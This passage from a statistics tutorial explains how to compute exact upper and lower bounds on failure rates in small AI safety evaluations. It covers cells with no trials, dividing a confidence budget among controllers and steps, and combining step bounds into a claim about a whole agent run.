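[k + z²/2 ± z · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For a one-sided bound at level η, z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability η, or 1.645 for η = 0.05. (The version printed in Lu's guide squares a term under the root that should not be squared, which makes its intervals too narrow.)

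Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods in order to choose the defaults for evalstats, a Python package that analyses small AI evaluations. The simulations of pass-or-fail data used 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98% and samples of up to 100 items, with 2,000 repetitions of each combination. For two-sided 95% intervals, the results were:

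| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |
| Normal curve | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |

Arawjo also found a similar pattern in small samples drawn from large real benchmarks. Wilson intervals covered the full benchmark's score 95.8% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals covered it 97.5% of the time. Wilson and Jeffreys scored best on a measure that combines interval width with a penalty for intervals that miss the score. Arawjo chose Wilson as the default over the Bayesian Jeffreys interval, preferring a frequentist method for consistency.

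Both studies rule out the normal approximation. The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson depends on whether the user needs average or guaranteed coverage. Coverage averaged over many true rates suits someone comparing dozens of models with middling scores, since errors above the stated level for some models offset errors below it for others. Guaranteed coverage holds at every true rate, including the unknown rate of the one system that a developer is about to release. In Arawjo's table, only Clopper-Pearson provided guaranteed coverage, with intervals about 10% wider than Wilson's.

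Failure rates close to 0 matter most in a safety evaluation, because a system that is nearly ready for release should have one. This weakens an argument Thulin reports for using average coverage, which is that the lowest coverage usually occurs when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, and that this part of the range may be uninteresting. Arawjo's simulated rates only range from 2% to 98%. With 100 trials and a true failure rate of 0.17%, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval misses the true rate whenever there is at least one failure, so its coverage is only about 84%.

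### Approximate bounds close to zero

One-sided bounds are a harder test for the approximate methods than two-sided intervals, because extra misses at one end can't be offset by fewer misses at the other. The comparison here adds two more of these methods. The Jeffreys bound adds half a failure and half a success to the data, then takes the Beta quantile Beta⁻¹(1 − η; k + ½, n − k + ½). The mid-P bound solves the same equation as the exact bound but counts only half the probability of the observed count. The next table gives each method's upper bounds for 100 trials at η = 0.05. The middle column shows how often the method misses a true rate just above its bound for zero failures.

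| Method | Bound after 0 failures | Chance of missing a rate just above it | Bound after 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.95% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Wilson | 2.63% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Mid-P | 2.28% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Jeffreys | 1.90% | 14.7% | 5.4% |
| Normal curve | 0% | almost 100% | 4.3% |

The middle column is easy to check. If the true rate is just above 2.63%, the Wilson bound falls below it when there are no failures, which happens with probability (1 − 0.0263)¹⁰⁰, or 6.9%. With more trials and no failures, the Wilson bound shrinks, but the chance of missing a true rate just above it settles at about 6.7%, above the intended 5%.

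An actual error probability of 6.9% instead of the stated 5% may be tolerable for a single bound, but the discrepancy is much larger for lower bounds at the small levels that a divided confidence budget requires. Suppose a developer gives one lower bound a level of η = 0.0005 and observes 1 event in 100 trials. The Wilson lower bound is 0.078%. If the true rate is just below that, the bound is wrong whenever the event occurs at least once in the 100 trials. The probability of this is about 7.6%, which is about 150 times the stated error probability and could use up most of a total budget of δ = 0.10. The exact lower bound is 0.0005%, which is almost no information, but one event in 100 trials can't support much more at that level of confidence. Thulin left the one-sided Wilson bound out of the comparison because it performed very poorly.

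At such small levels, the Wilson upper bound isn't even lower than the exact one. For 2 failures in 100 trials and η = 0.0005, the Wilson bound is 13.1% and the exact bound is 11.5%.

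## Cells with no failures, only failures or no trials

Most runs of a multi-step agent stop early, so the later steps in a count table may have few or no trials. The definition of the exact bound covers these cells, but the Beta formula can be undefined there, and some software returns an error or a missing value.

### The three cases

| Cell | Lower bound L | Upper bound U |
|---|---|---|
| No failures (k = 0, n ≥ 1) | 0 | 1 − η^(1/n) |
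| Only failures (k = n, n ≥ 1) | η^(1/n) | 1 |
| No trials (n = 0) | 0 | 1 |

The Beta formula doesn't work in these cases because at least one of its parameters is zero. The formula for L uses k, which is zero if no trials failed, and the formula for U uses n − k, which is zero if every trial failed. Both are zero in a cell with no trials. A Beta density with a zero parameter grows so fast near 0 or 1 that the area under it is infinite, so it has no quantiles.

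Inverting the test means keeping every rate it can't reject, which still gives bounds in these cases. If all n trials failed, the probability of n or fewer failures is 1 at every rate, so the test can't reject any rate and U is 1. Likewise, if no trials failed, the probability of 0 or more failures is 1 at every rate, so L is 0. With no trials, the count is 0 at every rate, so neither test can reject any rate and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

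A cell with no trials has an upper bound of 1, which is never wrong, so it adds nothing to the chance of a false statement. At η = 0.05, a cell with no failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of 2.95%, while a cell with no trials has an upper bound of 100%. Tables should always include n to distinguish these cells, since both have zero failures.

### Why zero, an average or a blank is unsafe

The simplest mistake is to enter 0 as the upper bound when no failure was observed. Suppose 1% of runs reach step 5, and some of those end in a false admission. About 19% of calibration sets of 166 runs will contain no run that reaches step 5. A developer who enters 0 whenever this happens will state a false bound about 19% of the time, however small η is. The earlier proof for random denominators relied on the bound being correct whenever the cell is empty.

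Filling an empty cell with the average of the other cells assumes that it resembles them. Steps usually differ, because the easy problems are solved first. Wang and colleagues reported the percentage of their 166 calibration problems that the agent with memory had solved by its first, second and third submissions. These percentages correspond to 100, 112 and 116 problems, so the first submission solved 60% of the problems, the second solved 12 of the remaining 66 (18%), and the third solved 4 of the remaining 54 (7%). Without data on third submissions, a developer who averaged the first two rates would have expected the third submission to solve 39% of the remaining problems, more than five times the observed rate.

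Leaving the cell out of a list of separate bounds is harmless, as long as readers know that the list doesn't cover it. But leaving it out of a calculation that combines the steps has the same effect as assuming that the step never produces a false admission.

### What the software returns

Common functions treat these inputs differently. In this table, NaN ("not a number") is the usual code for a missing or undefined result.

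| Function | k = 0, n ≥ 1 | k = n, n ≥ 1 | n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy `binomtest`, before version 1.18 | L = 0 | U = 1 | error |
| R `binom.test` | L = 0 | U = 1 | error |
| statsmodels `proportion_confint`, `method="beta"` | L = 0 | U = 1 | NaN for both |
| SciPy `beta.ppf` | NaN for L | NaN for U | NaN for both |
| R `qbeta` | L = 0 | U = 1 | L = 0, U = 1 |
| Excel `BETA.INV` | error for L | error for U | error for both |

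In statsmodels, a Python statistics package, the developer has to ask for the exact method, because the default is the normal approximation.

An error stops the program, unless the developer has set it to skip cells that cause errors. NaN is more dangerous because `U <= alpha` and `U > alpha` are both false when U is NaN. A program that releases a system only if `U <= alpha` will therefore hold it back, but one that blocks a system only if `U > alpha` will let it through. The Python library pandas skips NaN by default when it multiplies the values in a column or takes their maximum, so the cell is left out without a warning.

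SciPy 1.18 changed `binomtest` to accept arrays, so one call can now process a whole count table. The `binomtest` documentation doesn't specify a result for n = 0, so a developer should test that case or handle empty cells separately. The notes for SciPy 1.14 describe NaN as the correct result in almost all cases where a sample is too small for a statistical function. Code should still return the exact bound for an empty cell, because the bound has a value without data, unlike an average, for which NaN is reasonable. The Python functions `upper` and `lower` given earlier return the bounds in all three cases, because `upper` checks for k = n before anything else.

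### Empty cells and impossible steps

Wang and colleagues use two conventions that seem to conflict. If a cell has no calibration trials, they set the upper bound to 1. But if a run can never reach a step, they set the true rate of false admission at that step to 0.

The bounds describe what the developer knows about the system's failure rate, so they can differ from the rate itself. If no run can reach step 5, the proportion of runs at step 5 that end in a false admission is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The proof needs a value there, and any would do, because a step that never happens adds nothing to the overall chance of failure. Zero is convenient because it lies within the interval from 0 to 1 that an empty cell receives, so both bounds are still correct.

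A developer can't conclude from an empty cell that a step is impossible to reach and enter 0 as the upper bound. The cell for step 5 can be empty even if one run in a hundred reaches that step.

The design of a system can show that a step is never reached, which the counts alone cannot show. CP-Agent's simplest controller admits its first program without checking it, so every run ends at step 1. The developer can set T = 1 for that controller, which removes the cells for later steps.

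### When there is nothing to certify

The same caution applies to checks and admission rules. Wang and colleagues can tighten their bound on false admission by multiplying it by a bound on how often wrong programs pass a check. If they have no calibration data for a check, they set its factor to 1, as if every wrong program passed. The check may still catch mistakes in use, but it doesn't lower the calculated bound.

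Their theory also covers a gate that admits a program only if its risk score is at or below a threshold. The developer lists the possible thresholds in advance and, for each one, bounds the share of admitted programs that would be wrong. The gate then uses the highest threshold whose bound is within the risk budget α. If no threshold qualifies, the gate admits nothing, so the agent is useless at that step but can't exceed its risk budget.

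*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied a similar rule to an image classifier that can decline to answer. It compared five scores for spotting likely errors, with up to 21 thresholds for each and calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. A threshold that accepts no calibration images gets an upper bound of 1, as does one whose accepted images are all errors. If no threshold for a score meets the target, Gogulapati labels the score "not certified" and accepts no test images.

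With 250 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, two of the five scores accepted no test images. Both used the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class. A score based on the classifier's uncertainty alone accepted 71% of the test images. Gogulapati reports the error rate of the two scores that accepted none as undefined. Reporting it as 0% would have made them look like the most accurate of the five.

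Gogulapati also requires a rule to accept at least 20 calibration images, but the exact bound is much stricter. The study divides a 5% chance of error among 315 rules, which leaves each with a level of about 0.00016. At that level, 20 accepted images without an error give an upper bound of 35%, and a rule has to accept at least 171 without an error to bring the bound below 5%. Only 250 images were available, so a rule had to accept more than two thirds of them without an error, and one based on a weaker score could easily fail.

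### Nearly empty cells

A few trials are hardly better than none when the confidence budget has to cover many bounds. Wang and colleagues' bounds on false admission and clean success at each step have a level of η = 0.0005. At that level, the upper bounds are:

| Trials in the cell | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 99.95% | 100% |
| 5 | 78% | 90% |
| 20 | 32% | 40% |
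| 100 | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| 166 | 4.5% | 5.9% |

One trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 99.95%. Even 20 such trials don't rule out a failure rate of almost a third.

Lower bounds on success rates have the same weakness. If all five runs at a step succeed, the lower bound is 22%. This matters most in a claim about the whole run, because a single step with an upper bound near 1 on its failure rate can make the overall bound uninformative.

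### Merging cells and collecting more trials

A developer can merge steps with little data if each run counts only once. In the invented log of six runs, steps 2 and 3 can form a single cell containing the four runs that reached step 2. One of them, run E, ended in a false admission, so k = 1 and n = 4. The bound then applies to the chance that a run reaching step 2 ends in a false admission at that step or later. Adding the two columns would give n = 6 because it would count runs D and F twice.

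The developer has to decide how to merge cells before seeing the outcomes, because afterwards it is easy to hide a failure by merging its cell with a neighbour that had none. The decision can still depend on the number of trials. For example, a rule written in advance could merge the first step that fewer than 20 runs reach with all later steps. This is safe because the number of runs that begin a step is fixed before any of them can fail there.

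Merging different controllers or types of problem changes the claim, because the bound then covers only their average failure rate. If 5% of the trials come from a cell that fails 40% of the time and the rest never fail, the average is 2%. Merging is therefore unsuitable when the small cell is the one people are worried about.

The developer can also collect more trials for the sparse cell. The new problems must come from the same source as before, because choosing hard ones would produce trials of the later steps faster but change the rate being measured. The developer can keep going until 20 runs have reached step 5, because whether a run gets there doesn't depend on what it does at that step. But the extra runs shouldn't count towards earlier steps, because the outcomes of those steps helped decide when to stop.

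This can take many runs. If 2% of runs reach step 5, getting 20 trials there takes about 1,000 runs, and the upper bound at η = 0.0005 is still 32% even if none of the 20 trials fails. Extra trials are more useful for cells that the developer can fill directly, such as a check tested on too few wrong programs. Planting bugs in correct programs is a quick way to get more wrong programs, but the check may catch planted bugs more easily than the agent's own mistakes.

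### Stopping earlier or bounding the chance of arrival

Lowering the step limit removes the sparse cells. In Wang and colleagues' figures for the agent with memory, the third submission solved only 4 more of the 166 problems, so giving up earlier can mean losing few solutions. If the bounds for all five steps hold jointly, the developer may choose the limit after seeing them. The agent must behave the same way in the early steps whatever the limit is, and it might not if its prompt included the number of attempts remaining.

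For a rare step, it is often better to bound the chance of reaching it. If none of 166 runs reached step 5, the upper bound on that chance is U(0, 166, 0.0005), or 4.5%. Step 5 then adds at most 4.5 percentage points to the overall rate, even if every run that reaches it ends in a false admission.

The same idea helps when a few runs do reach the step. Suppose 3 of 166 runs reach step 5 and none ends in a false admission there. The upper bound on the false admission rate among runs that reach step 5 is 92%, which is almost useless. But the developer can also count false admissions at step 5 across all 166 runs. There are none, so at most 4.5% of new runs will end in one, at the same level of confidence. Bounding the chance of reaching step 5 and the false admission rate there separately, then multiplying, would give 7.5% and use two shares of the confidence budget. The 4.5% applies to a run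 that is just starting, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a program already admitted at step 5.

### What a prior would add

A Bayesian analysis can give an empty cell an upper bound below 1, but only because of the prior. If the prior makes all failure rates equally likely, the upper bound at η = 0.0005 is 99.95%, barely below 1.

A more optimistic prior has a larger effect. The Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19 has an average failure rate of 5%. In an empty cell, it gives a 95% upper bound of 14.6%, the same bound that 19 real trials without a failure would give. If the true rate is 40%, this bound is too low every time the cell is empty.

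A hierarchical model lets the failure rates differ between cells and estimates the prior from the cells that have data. The variation among those cells indicates how far the missing cell's rate might lie from the average. This is better than copying the average, but it assumes there is no reason to expect the missing cell to be better or worse than the others. That may be reasonable for a set of similar tasks. It is harder to defend for the last step of a run, because a problem reaches that step only if every earlier attempt failed to solve it.

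Such a model can help a developer decide where to collect more data. Its bound should not go into the same confidence budget as the exact ones, because its error probability is averaged over the prior distribution of failure rates and may be higher at the true rate.

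## Dividing the confidence budget among steps, controllers and checks

The level of 0.0005 in the last section comes from dividing the confidence budget. Wang and colleagues need many bounds to hold at the same time, so each one can use only a small part of δ. The procedure is short:

1. List every bound that will appear in a claim or affect a choice.
2. Give each bound a level η, so that the levels add up to at most δ.
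3. Compute each bound at its own level.

The developer has to choose the list of bounds and their confidence levels before looking at the calibration set. The union bound then guarantees that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

### CP-Agent's 125 bounds

Wang and colleagues set δ = 0.10 and divide it into four parts of 0.025, one for each kind of bound. Five controllers and up to five steps make 25 combinations, and each combination gets bounds of every kind:

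| What the bounds limit | Number | Level of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False admissions (upper bound) and clean successes (lower bound) among active runs | 2 × 25 = 50 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| Share of admitted programs that are wrong | 25 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Chance that a program is wrong and gets past the prober | 25 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Chance that such a program also passes the tests | 25 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
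| All | 125 | | 0.10 |

The last two kinds are on the list because multiplying them gives a second upper bound on false admissions, and Wang and colleagues use the lower of the two bounds. This is safe only if both bounds have a confidence level.

The list should also include any bound a report will quote. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound of 46% on the share of wrong programs that get past the prober, and a lower bound of 71% on the share of correct programs that do. The four parts already use the whole budget, so the joint 90% confidence does not cover these two bounds.

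The factor for the controllers is easy to forget. Wang and colleagues' general formulas divide the budget among the steps of one controller, and the factor of five appears only when they choose specific numbers. Someone who applied the general formulas to all five controllers would use levels of 0.0025 and 0.005. These add up to 50 × 0.0025 + 75 × 0.005 = 0.50, so the union bound would guarantee only 50% confidence instead of 90%. The mistake would be hard to notice in the results, because for 166 active runs without a false admission, the upper bound would be 3.5% instead of 4.5%.

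Listing bounds that nobody needs is the opposite mistake, and it does less harm. The first two controllers have no prober, only the last two have generated tests, and the first controller never gets past step 1. Removing the bounds these facts make unnecessary leaves 88. If the remaining bounds in each part shared that part's 0.025, the 4.5% would fall only to 4.4%.

### Why the controllers count

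All five controllers use up part of the budget, even if the developer releases only one. The developer chooses which one to release after seeing the results, and a controller can get the best result by luck.

Suppose five controllers each fail 8% of the time, and a developer tests each on its own 100 problems. The 95% upper bound for any one controller has a 3.7% chance of being below 8%. If the developer picks the controller with the lowest bound, that bound is too low whenever any of the five is, which happens about 17% of the time. Using a level of 0.01 for each bound reduces this to about 1.2%.

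Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe the same problem for settings that developers tune after training, such as confidence thresholds. The setting with the lowest observed error may rank first because of chance in the sample. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, call this a winner's curse and estimate its size for rules that decide which cases a classifier should answer. If a rule consists of k separate yes-or-no choices, the rule that performs best on a sample of n appears better than it is by about √(k/n).

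Experiments in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026) show the same effect. They used classifiers that start with some of their inputs and can acquire more before answering. The inputs a classifier has when it stops form its "pattern", and the aim was an error rate of at most 10% in every pattern where it answers. Baghi split the data at random 50 times and used part of each split to choose the confidence cutoff at which the classifier stops. When the choice relied on observed error rates, every split of all three datasets had at least one pattern above 10%. This fell to 12%, 12% and 2% of the splits when each cutoff had to pass an exact test at the full δ of 0.10. With joint control over all the cutoffs and patterns, no split had a pattern above 10%.

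Each candidate threshold needs a share of the confidence budget, for the same reason that each controller does. Wang and colleagues allow only one admission threshold per step. If they chose among 20, each bound on the share of wrong programs would have a level of 0.00005 instead of 0.001. A step would then need 94 admitted programs without an error, instead of 66, to meet their risk budget of 10%.

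### A proof that covers any choice

Let G be the event that every bound on the list holds, so P(G) ≥ 1 − δ. Let C be the controller that the developer picks, by any rule at all. Whenever G happens, the bound for every listed controller holds, and C is one of them. Writing q for a controller's true failure rate and U for its upper bound,

P(q_C ≤ U_C) ≥ P(G) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof holds however the developer picks C, whether by the bounds, the success rates, the cost of each controller or a hunch. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding result for settings that pass a joint test. A user may pick any of these settings, such as the one that performs best on some other measure, and may use the same data to choose it.

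Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use this freedom to choose a prompt for a language model that checks whether requests are attacks. An automatic optimizer first writes N prompts from training data. The researchers then use held-out data to compute an exact upper bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate at level δ/N. They discard the prompts whose bound exceeds α and, from the rest, pick the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests.

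The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of controller. The probability that the chosen controller's bound is wrong is at most δ overall, but it can be higher in the cases where the developer picks controller 2. If controller 2 usually wins only after a lucky sample, its bound may be wrong in most of those cases, but these errors must be rare enough to keep the overall probability of error at or below δ.

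The proof also needs a list that doesn't depend on the calibration data. A second method from Jawad and colleagues rewrites prompts in response to earlier results on that data. If each test returned only "pass" or "fail", the eleventh prompt could be any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts, one for each sequence of ten results, and its level would have to allow for all of them. The method limits what each test reveals, counts the possible histories and divides the level by that number. The number of tests doesn't have to be fixed in advance, because later tests get shares that shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These shares have a finite sum even if the series never ends, so they can be scaled to add up to δ.

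### When every bound must pass

Choosing any controller that passes requires dividing δ among the candidates. When a release decision depends on several failure rates and every bound must pass, each bound can use the full δ.

*SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies a system that cleans up microscope images of semiconductors before a detector looks for defects. For each image, the system returns the original or one of five restored versions, or asks for human review. Yang and Wang bound how often the detector misses most of a defect and how often it reacts to too much of the clean area. They split δ = 0.10 equally, giving each bound a level of 0.05. The system passes only if both bounds are at most 15%, the limit for each failure rate.

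The release decision doesn't require this split. If the true rate of missed defects is above 15%, the system can pass only if the bound on that rate is too low, which has probability at most η. The same argument applies to the other rate, so the chance of a false pass is at most η, rather than 2η, whichever rate is too high. Yang and Wang could therefore have used η = 0.10 for each bound. They need the split only if they want to claim that both bounds hold at once.

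They recomputed the bounds without the split to see whether it had caused the failures. Of five training runs of the system, two produced no usable threshold for returning images. These are the bounds for the other three:

| Training run | Failure | Count | Bound at η = 0.05 | Bound at η = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | Missed defect | 20 of 169 | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| 207 | Reaction to clean area | 21 of 182 | 16.2% | 15.2% |
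| 211 | Missed defect | 14 of 158 | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 211 | Reaction to clean area | 12 of 169 | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 223 | Missed defect | 1 of 123 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 223 | Reaction to clean area | 15 of 133 | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Only run 211 passes, with or without the split, which only halves δ. A finer split could have changed the result. At CP-Agent's level of 0.0005, run 211's 12 failures in 169 would give a bound of 15.9%, and it would fail too.

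Passing is also not enough to justify releasing run 211. Yang and Wang point out that each of the five runs had its own budget of 0.10, so the union bound for picking any run that passes is 5 × 0.10 = 0.50. They treat the five results as a measure of how much training varies and do not select a winner.

Cieślak and Czyżewski apply the same reasoning to an auditor who doubts a vendor's claim that at least one rule on a list meets a standard. The auditor can reject the claim if every rule fails its own test. If the claim is true, at least one rule meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if that rule fails its test by mistake. The significance level therefore doesn't depend on the length of the list, but a longer list requires more data because a bad rule is more likely to look acceptable by chance.

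### The cost is logarithmic

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound is about ln(1/η)/n. If K bounds share δ equally, each has a level of δ/K, and the bound becomes

U ≈ [ln(1/δ) + ln K] / n

The division therefore multiplies the bound by about 1 + ln K / ln(1/δ). For δ = 0.05 and five controllers, that is 1.54 rather than 5:

| Bounds sharing δ = 0.05 | Approximate widening | Bound after 0 failures in 100 trials |
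|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.95% |
| 5 | 1.54 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2.54 | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.31 | 9.4% |

The logarithm appears because each further trial multiplies the chance of a clean record by the same factor, which would be 0.9 if the true failure rate were 10%. At that rate, about seven more clean trials halve the chance, which is enough to allow for a list twice as long.

Dividing the budget raises the bound by a smaller factor when the data contain failures. For 2 failures in 100 trials, dividing δ = 0.05 by five raises the bound from 6.2% to 8.1%, a factor of 1.32. CP-Agent starts from δ = 0.10, and with no observed failures, a bound at level 0.001 is about three times as high as a single bound that uses the whole budget.

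A threefold increase is still too much for a small cell. Baghi compared exact tests that used the full δ in each pattern with tests that held jointly for all patterns. Switching to the joint tests reduced the share of cases that the classifier could answer only from 35.0% to 30.5% on one dataset and from 20.3% to 18.8% on another. On the third dataset, which had the fewest cases per pattern, the share fell from 36.2% to 1.4%.

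### Unequal shares

The levels don't have to be equal. If a developer expects one controller to do best, they can give it a larger share. With δ = 0.05, that controller might get 0.03 and each of the other four 0.005. If there are no failures, its bound is then 1.17 times as high as it would be with the whole 0.05, and the others' bounds are 1.77 times as high. With equal shares, all five bounds would be 1.54 times as high.

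For the steps of one controller, there is a best division. Suppose the developer wants to bound the chance of a false admission anywhere in a run, by multiplying the chances of avoiding one at each step. If no step has any failures, 1 − Uᵢ equals ηᵢ^(1/nᵢ) at step i, and the bound for the run is

1 − exp(−Σᵢ ln(1/ηᵢ)/nᵢ)

It is lowest when the sum is lowest. Adding a tiny amount ε to ηᵢ reduces the sum by ε/(ηᵢnᵢ). If this saving were larger at one step than at another, the developer could do better by moving some of the budget to that step. At the best division, the savings are equal, so ηᵢnᵢ is the same at every step:

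ηᵢ = δ · (1/nᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/nⱼ)

The steps with the fewest trials get the largest shares. For 300, 100 and 20 trials and δ = 0.05, the result is:

| Trials | Equal level | Bound | Level in proportion to 1/n | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0167 | 1.4% | 0.0026 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.0167 | 4.0% | 0.0079 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 0.0167 | 18.5% | 0.0395 | 14.9% |
| Whole run | 0.05 | 22.8% | 0.05 | 20.5% |

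The weights must come from a pilot, meaning earlier runs outside the calibration set. The calibration counts are unsuitable because the number of runs that reach step 2 depends on what happened at step 1. If few runs end at step 1, there are few false admissions there, and its bound is low. More runs then reach step 2, which makes the formula move budget from step 2 to step 1. Step 1 would get its largest level when its bound is already most likely to be too low, and the error probabilities could add up to more than δ.

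The level for a step can safely depend on how many of the controller's runs reached that step and each earlier one, because those counts are fixed before any run can fail at that step. It must not depend on later steps or on other controllers' results on the same problems.

A pilot that predicts the trial counts poorly does little harm. If the pilot suggests 300, 100 and 20 trials but the calibration set has 300, 60 and 50, the weighted levels give a whole-run bound of 15.2%, compared with 15.1% for equal levels. The formula does not help with a step that hardly any run reaches, because it would assign most of the budget to a bound that stays close to 1. Merging that step with its neighbour works better.

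### Šidák, Holm and corrections for discrete data

If the errors in m bounds are independent, each bound can use the Šidák level, 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), instead of δ/m. For two bounds and δ = 0.10, this raises the level from 0.05 to 0.0513. In Yang and Wang's recomputation, the change lowered one bound from 11.3% to 11.2% and left the others the same to a tenth of a percentage point. Even with 125 bounds, the level rises by only about 5%, which lowers a bound by less than 1% of its value. Independence would be a strong assumption for CP-Agent because its controllers all work on the same problems, and the gain is too small to justify it.

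Holm's method helps more and allows any dependence between the tests, but it only sorts controllers into those that pass a fixed failure-rate limit α and those that don't. For each of m controllers, the developer calculates a p-value, which is the chance of seeing at most the observed number of failures if the true rate were exactly α. The developer then compares the smallest p-value with δ/m, the next with δ/(m − 1), and so on, passing each controller until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

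Suppose five controllers have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 failures in 100 trials each, with α = 10% and δ = 0.05. With equal shares, the first three pass, but the controller with 4 failures does not, because its bound is 11.2%. It passes under Holm's method, because its p-value of 0.0237 is below the threshold of 0.05/2 = 0.025.

To see why this is valid, suppose b of the controllers have true failure rates above α. When the first of these passes, at most m − b good ones have passed before it, so its p-value was at most δ/b. The chance that any of the b bad controllers has a p-value that small is at most b · δ/b = δ.

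Baghi applied Holm's method to a list of nine combinations of policy and pattern for a system that looks for signs of a heart attack in electrocardiograms. The selected policy answered 71.2% of held-out patients and disagreed with the cardiologist on 7.4% of those. But it was right for only 65.8% of the answered patients who had the diagnosis. The list included no bound for that group, so the guarantee did not cover it.

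For CP-Agent, Holm's method can't replace the division of δ, because Wang and colleagues go on to multiply the bounds and therefore need figures.

Tarone's correction gives some controllers a larger share of δ by leaving out any that couldn't pass even with no failures. Such controllers exist because failure counts are whole numbers, so each test has a smallest possible p-value. Suppose a developer tests three controllers on 100, 50 and 30 problems, again with α = 10% and δ = 0.05. With no failures, the third has a p-value of 0.9³⁰ = 0.042, so it couldn't pass even if δ were split between only two controllers, at 0.025 each. The other two can therefore have 0.025 each instead of 0.0167, and the one with 100 problems may have 4 failures instead of 3. Zhu and Guo (2019), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, extend the idea by using every p-value that each test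 could produce, not only the smallest. They prove that their versions of the equal split and of Holm's method remain valid however the tests depend on each other, and that their equal split never passes fewer candidates than Tarone's correction. These corrections suit controllers tested on a fixed number of problems. They are riskier for the steps of a run, where the number of trials at one step depends on the outcomes of another.

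### A fresh sample for the winner

A developer can avoid dividing δ by testing only the selected candidate, at the full δ, on fresh problems. Ruan and colleagues do this after their search. Baghi's main method does it within each pattern, choosing a confidence cutoff on half of the cases and testing it once on the other half.

The disadvantage is that the bound is computed from only half the data. With no failures, halving the sample roughly doubles the bound, while sharing δ equally among K controllers multiplies it by roughly 1 + ln K / ln(1/δ). The two bounds are equal when K = 1/δ, which is 20 controllers for δ = 0.05. With 166 problems, five controllers and no failures, sharing gives a bound of 2.7% and halving gives 3.5%.

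Halving compares more favorably with sharing when there are failures. With 8 failures in 166 problems, or 4 in 83 after halving, sharing gives the lower bound for up to eight controllers, and halving does for nine or more. With five controllers, the bound is 10.2% for sharing and 10.7% for halving. For a search over thousands of settings, a fresh sample is clearly better, and it also allows candidates that nobody listed in advance.

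### Testing in a fixed order

In fixed-sequence testing, the developer puts the candidates in order, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. If the first bad candidate in the order fails, testing stops before it reaches any other bad one. The developer can therefore certify a bad candidate only if that first one passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend testing candidates in a fixed sequence when they have a natural order, such as thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. The order must not depend on the calibration data. A bad order can't make the result invalid, but it can stop the testing too early. If nobody knows where the good candidates are, the sequence can start at several points, with δ divided among them. They also describe a more general method that transfers the share of δ from a candidate that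 passes to other candidates, by rules fixed in advance.

Baghi calculates how much data an ordering can save. The example has 20 cutoffs and eight patterns, with δ = 0.10. A correction for all 160 combinations gives each a level of 0.000625. If the cutoffs within each pattern have a fixed order, only the eight patterns have to share δ, and the level is 0.0125. These are the numbers of error-free cases that a pattern needs before it can pass:

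| Correction | Cases for α = 10% | Cases for α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None (one test at the full δ) | 22 | 45 |
| For 8 patterns, with cutoffs in a fixed order | 42 | 86 |
| For all 160 combinations | 71 | 144 |

Using a fixed order instead of Holm's method helps most when data are scarce. On the dataset with the fewest cases per pattern, the classifier could answer 3.3% of cases with Holm's method and 36.3% with a fixed order. On the other two datasets, the fixed order raised the share only from 91.4% to 93.8% and from 77.0% to 77.7%.

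In these experiments, the order of the cutoffs came from a separate part of the data. Baghi also tried ordering the patterns themselves, from most cases to fewest. The number of cases was a poor predictor of which patterns would pass, and on average the sequence stopped before certifying any. This ordering was the weakest joint method in that comparison, behind even an equal split.

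## From step bounds to a claim about the whole run

Someone deciding whether to release an agent wants to know how often a whole run fails. A developer can score each run by how it ended and compute one bound from the number of failures, or bound the failure rate at each step and combine the results. This choice affects the final bound far more than how they divide δ.

Suppose that 300 runs of up to five steps all remain active through the fifth step and contain no false admissions, and that δ = 0.05. The direct bound on the share of runs with a false admission is U(0, 300, 0.05), or 1.0%. To combine step bounds, the developer gives each step a level of 0.01, so each step's upper bound is 1.52%. A run then avoids a false admission with probability at least (1 − 0.0152)⁵, or 92.6%, so the combined bound is 7.4%. Both bounds are valid and use the same 300 runs.

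### Why steps cost more than controllers

The combined bound is high because it allows every step to have its worst plausible rate at the same time. A step with a false admission rate of 1.5% has about a 1% chance of producing 300 clean results, but an agent with that rate at all five steps has a chance of only about 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, of completing 300 clean runs. The direct test rules this agent out, but the step bounds can't because each one uses the evidence from a single step.

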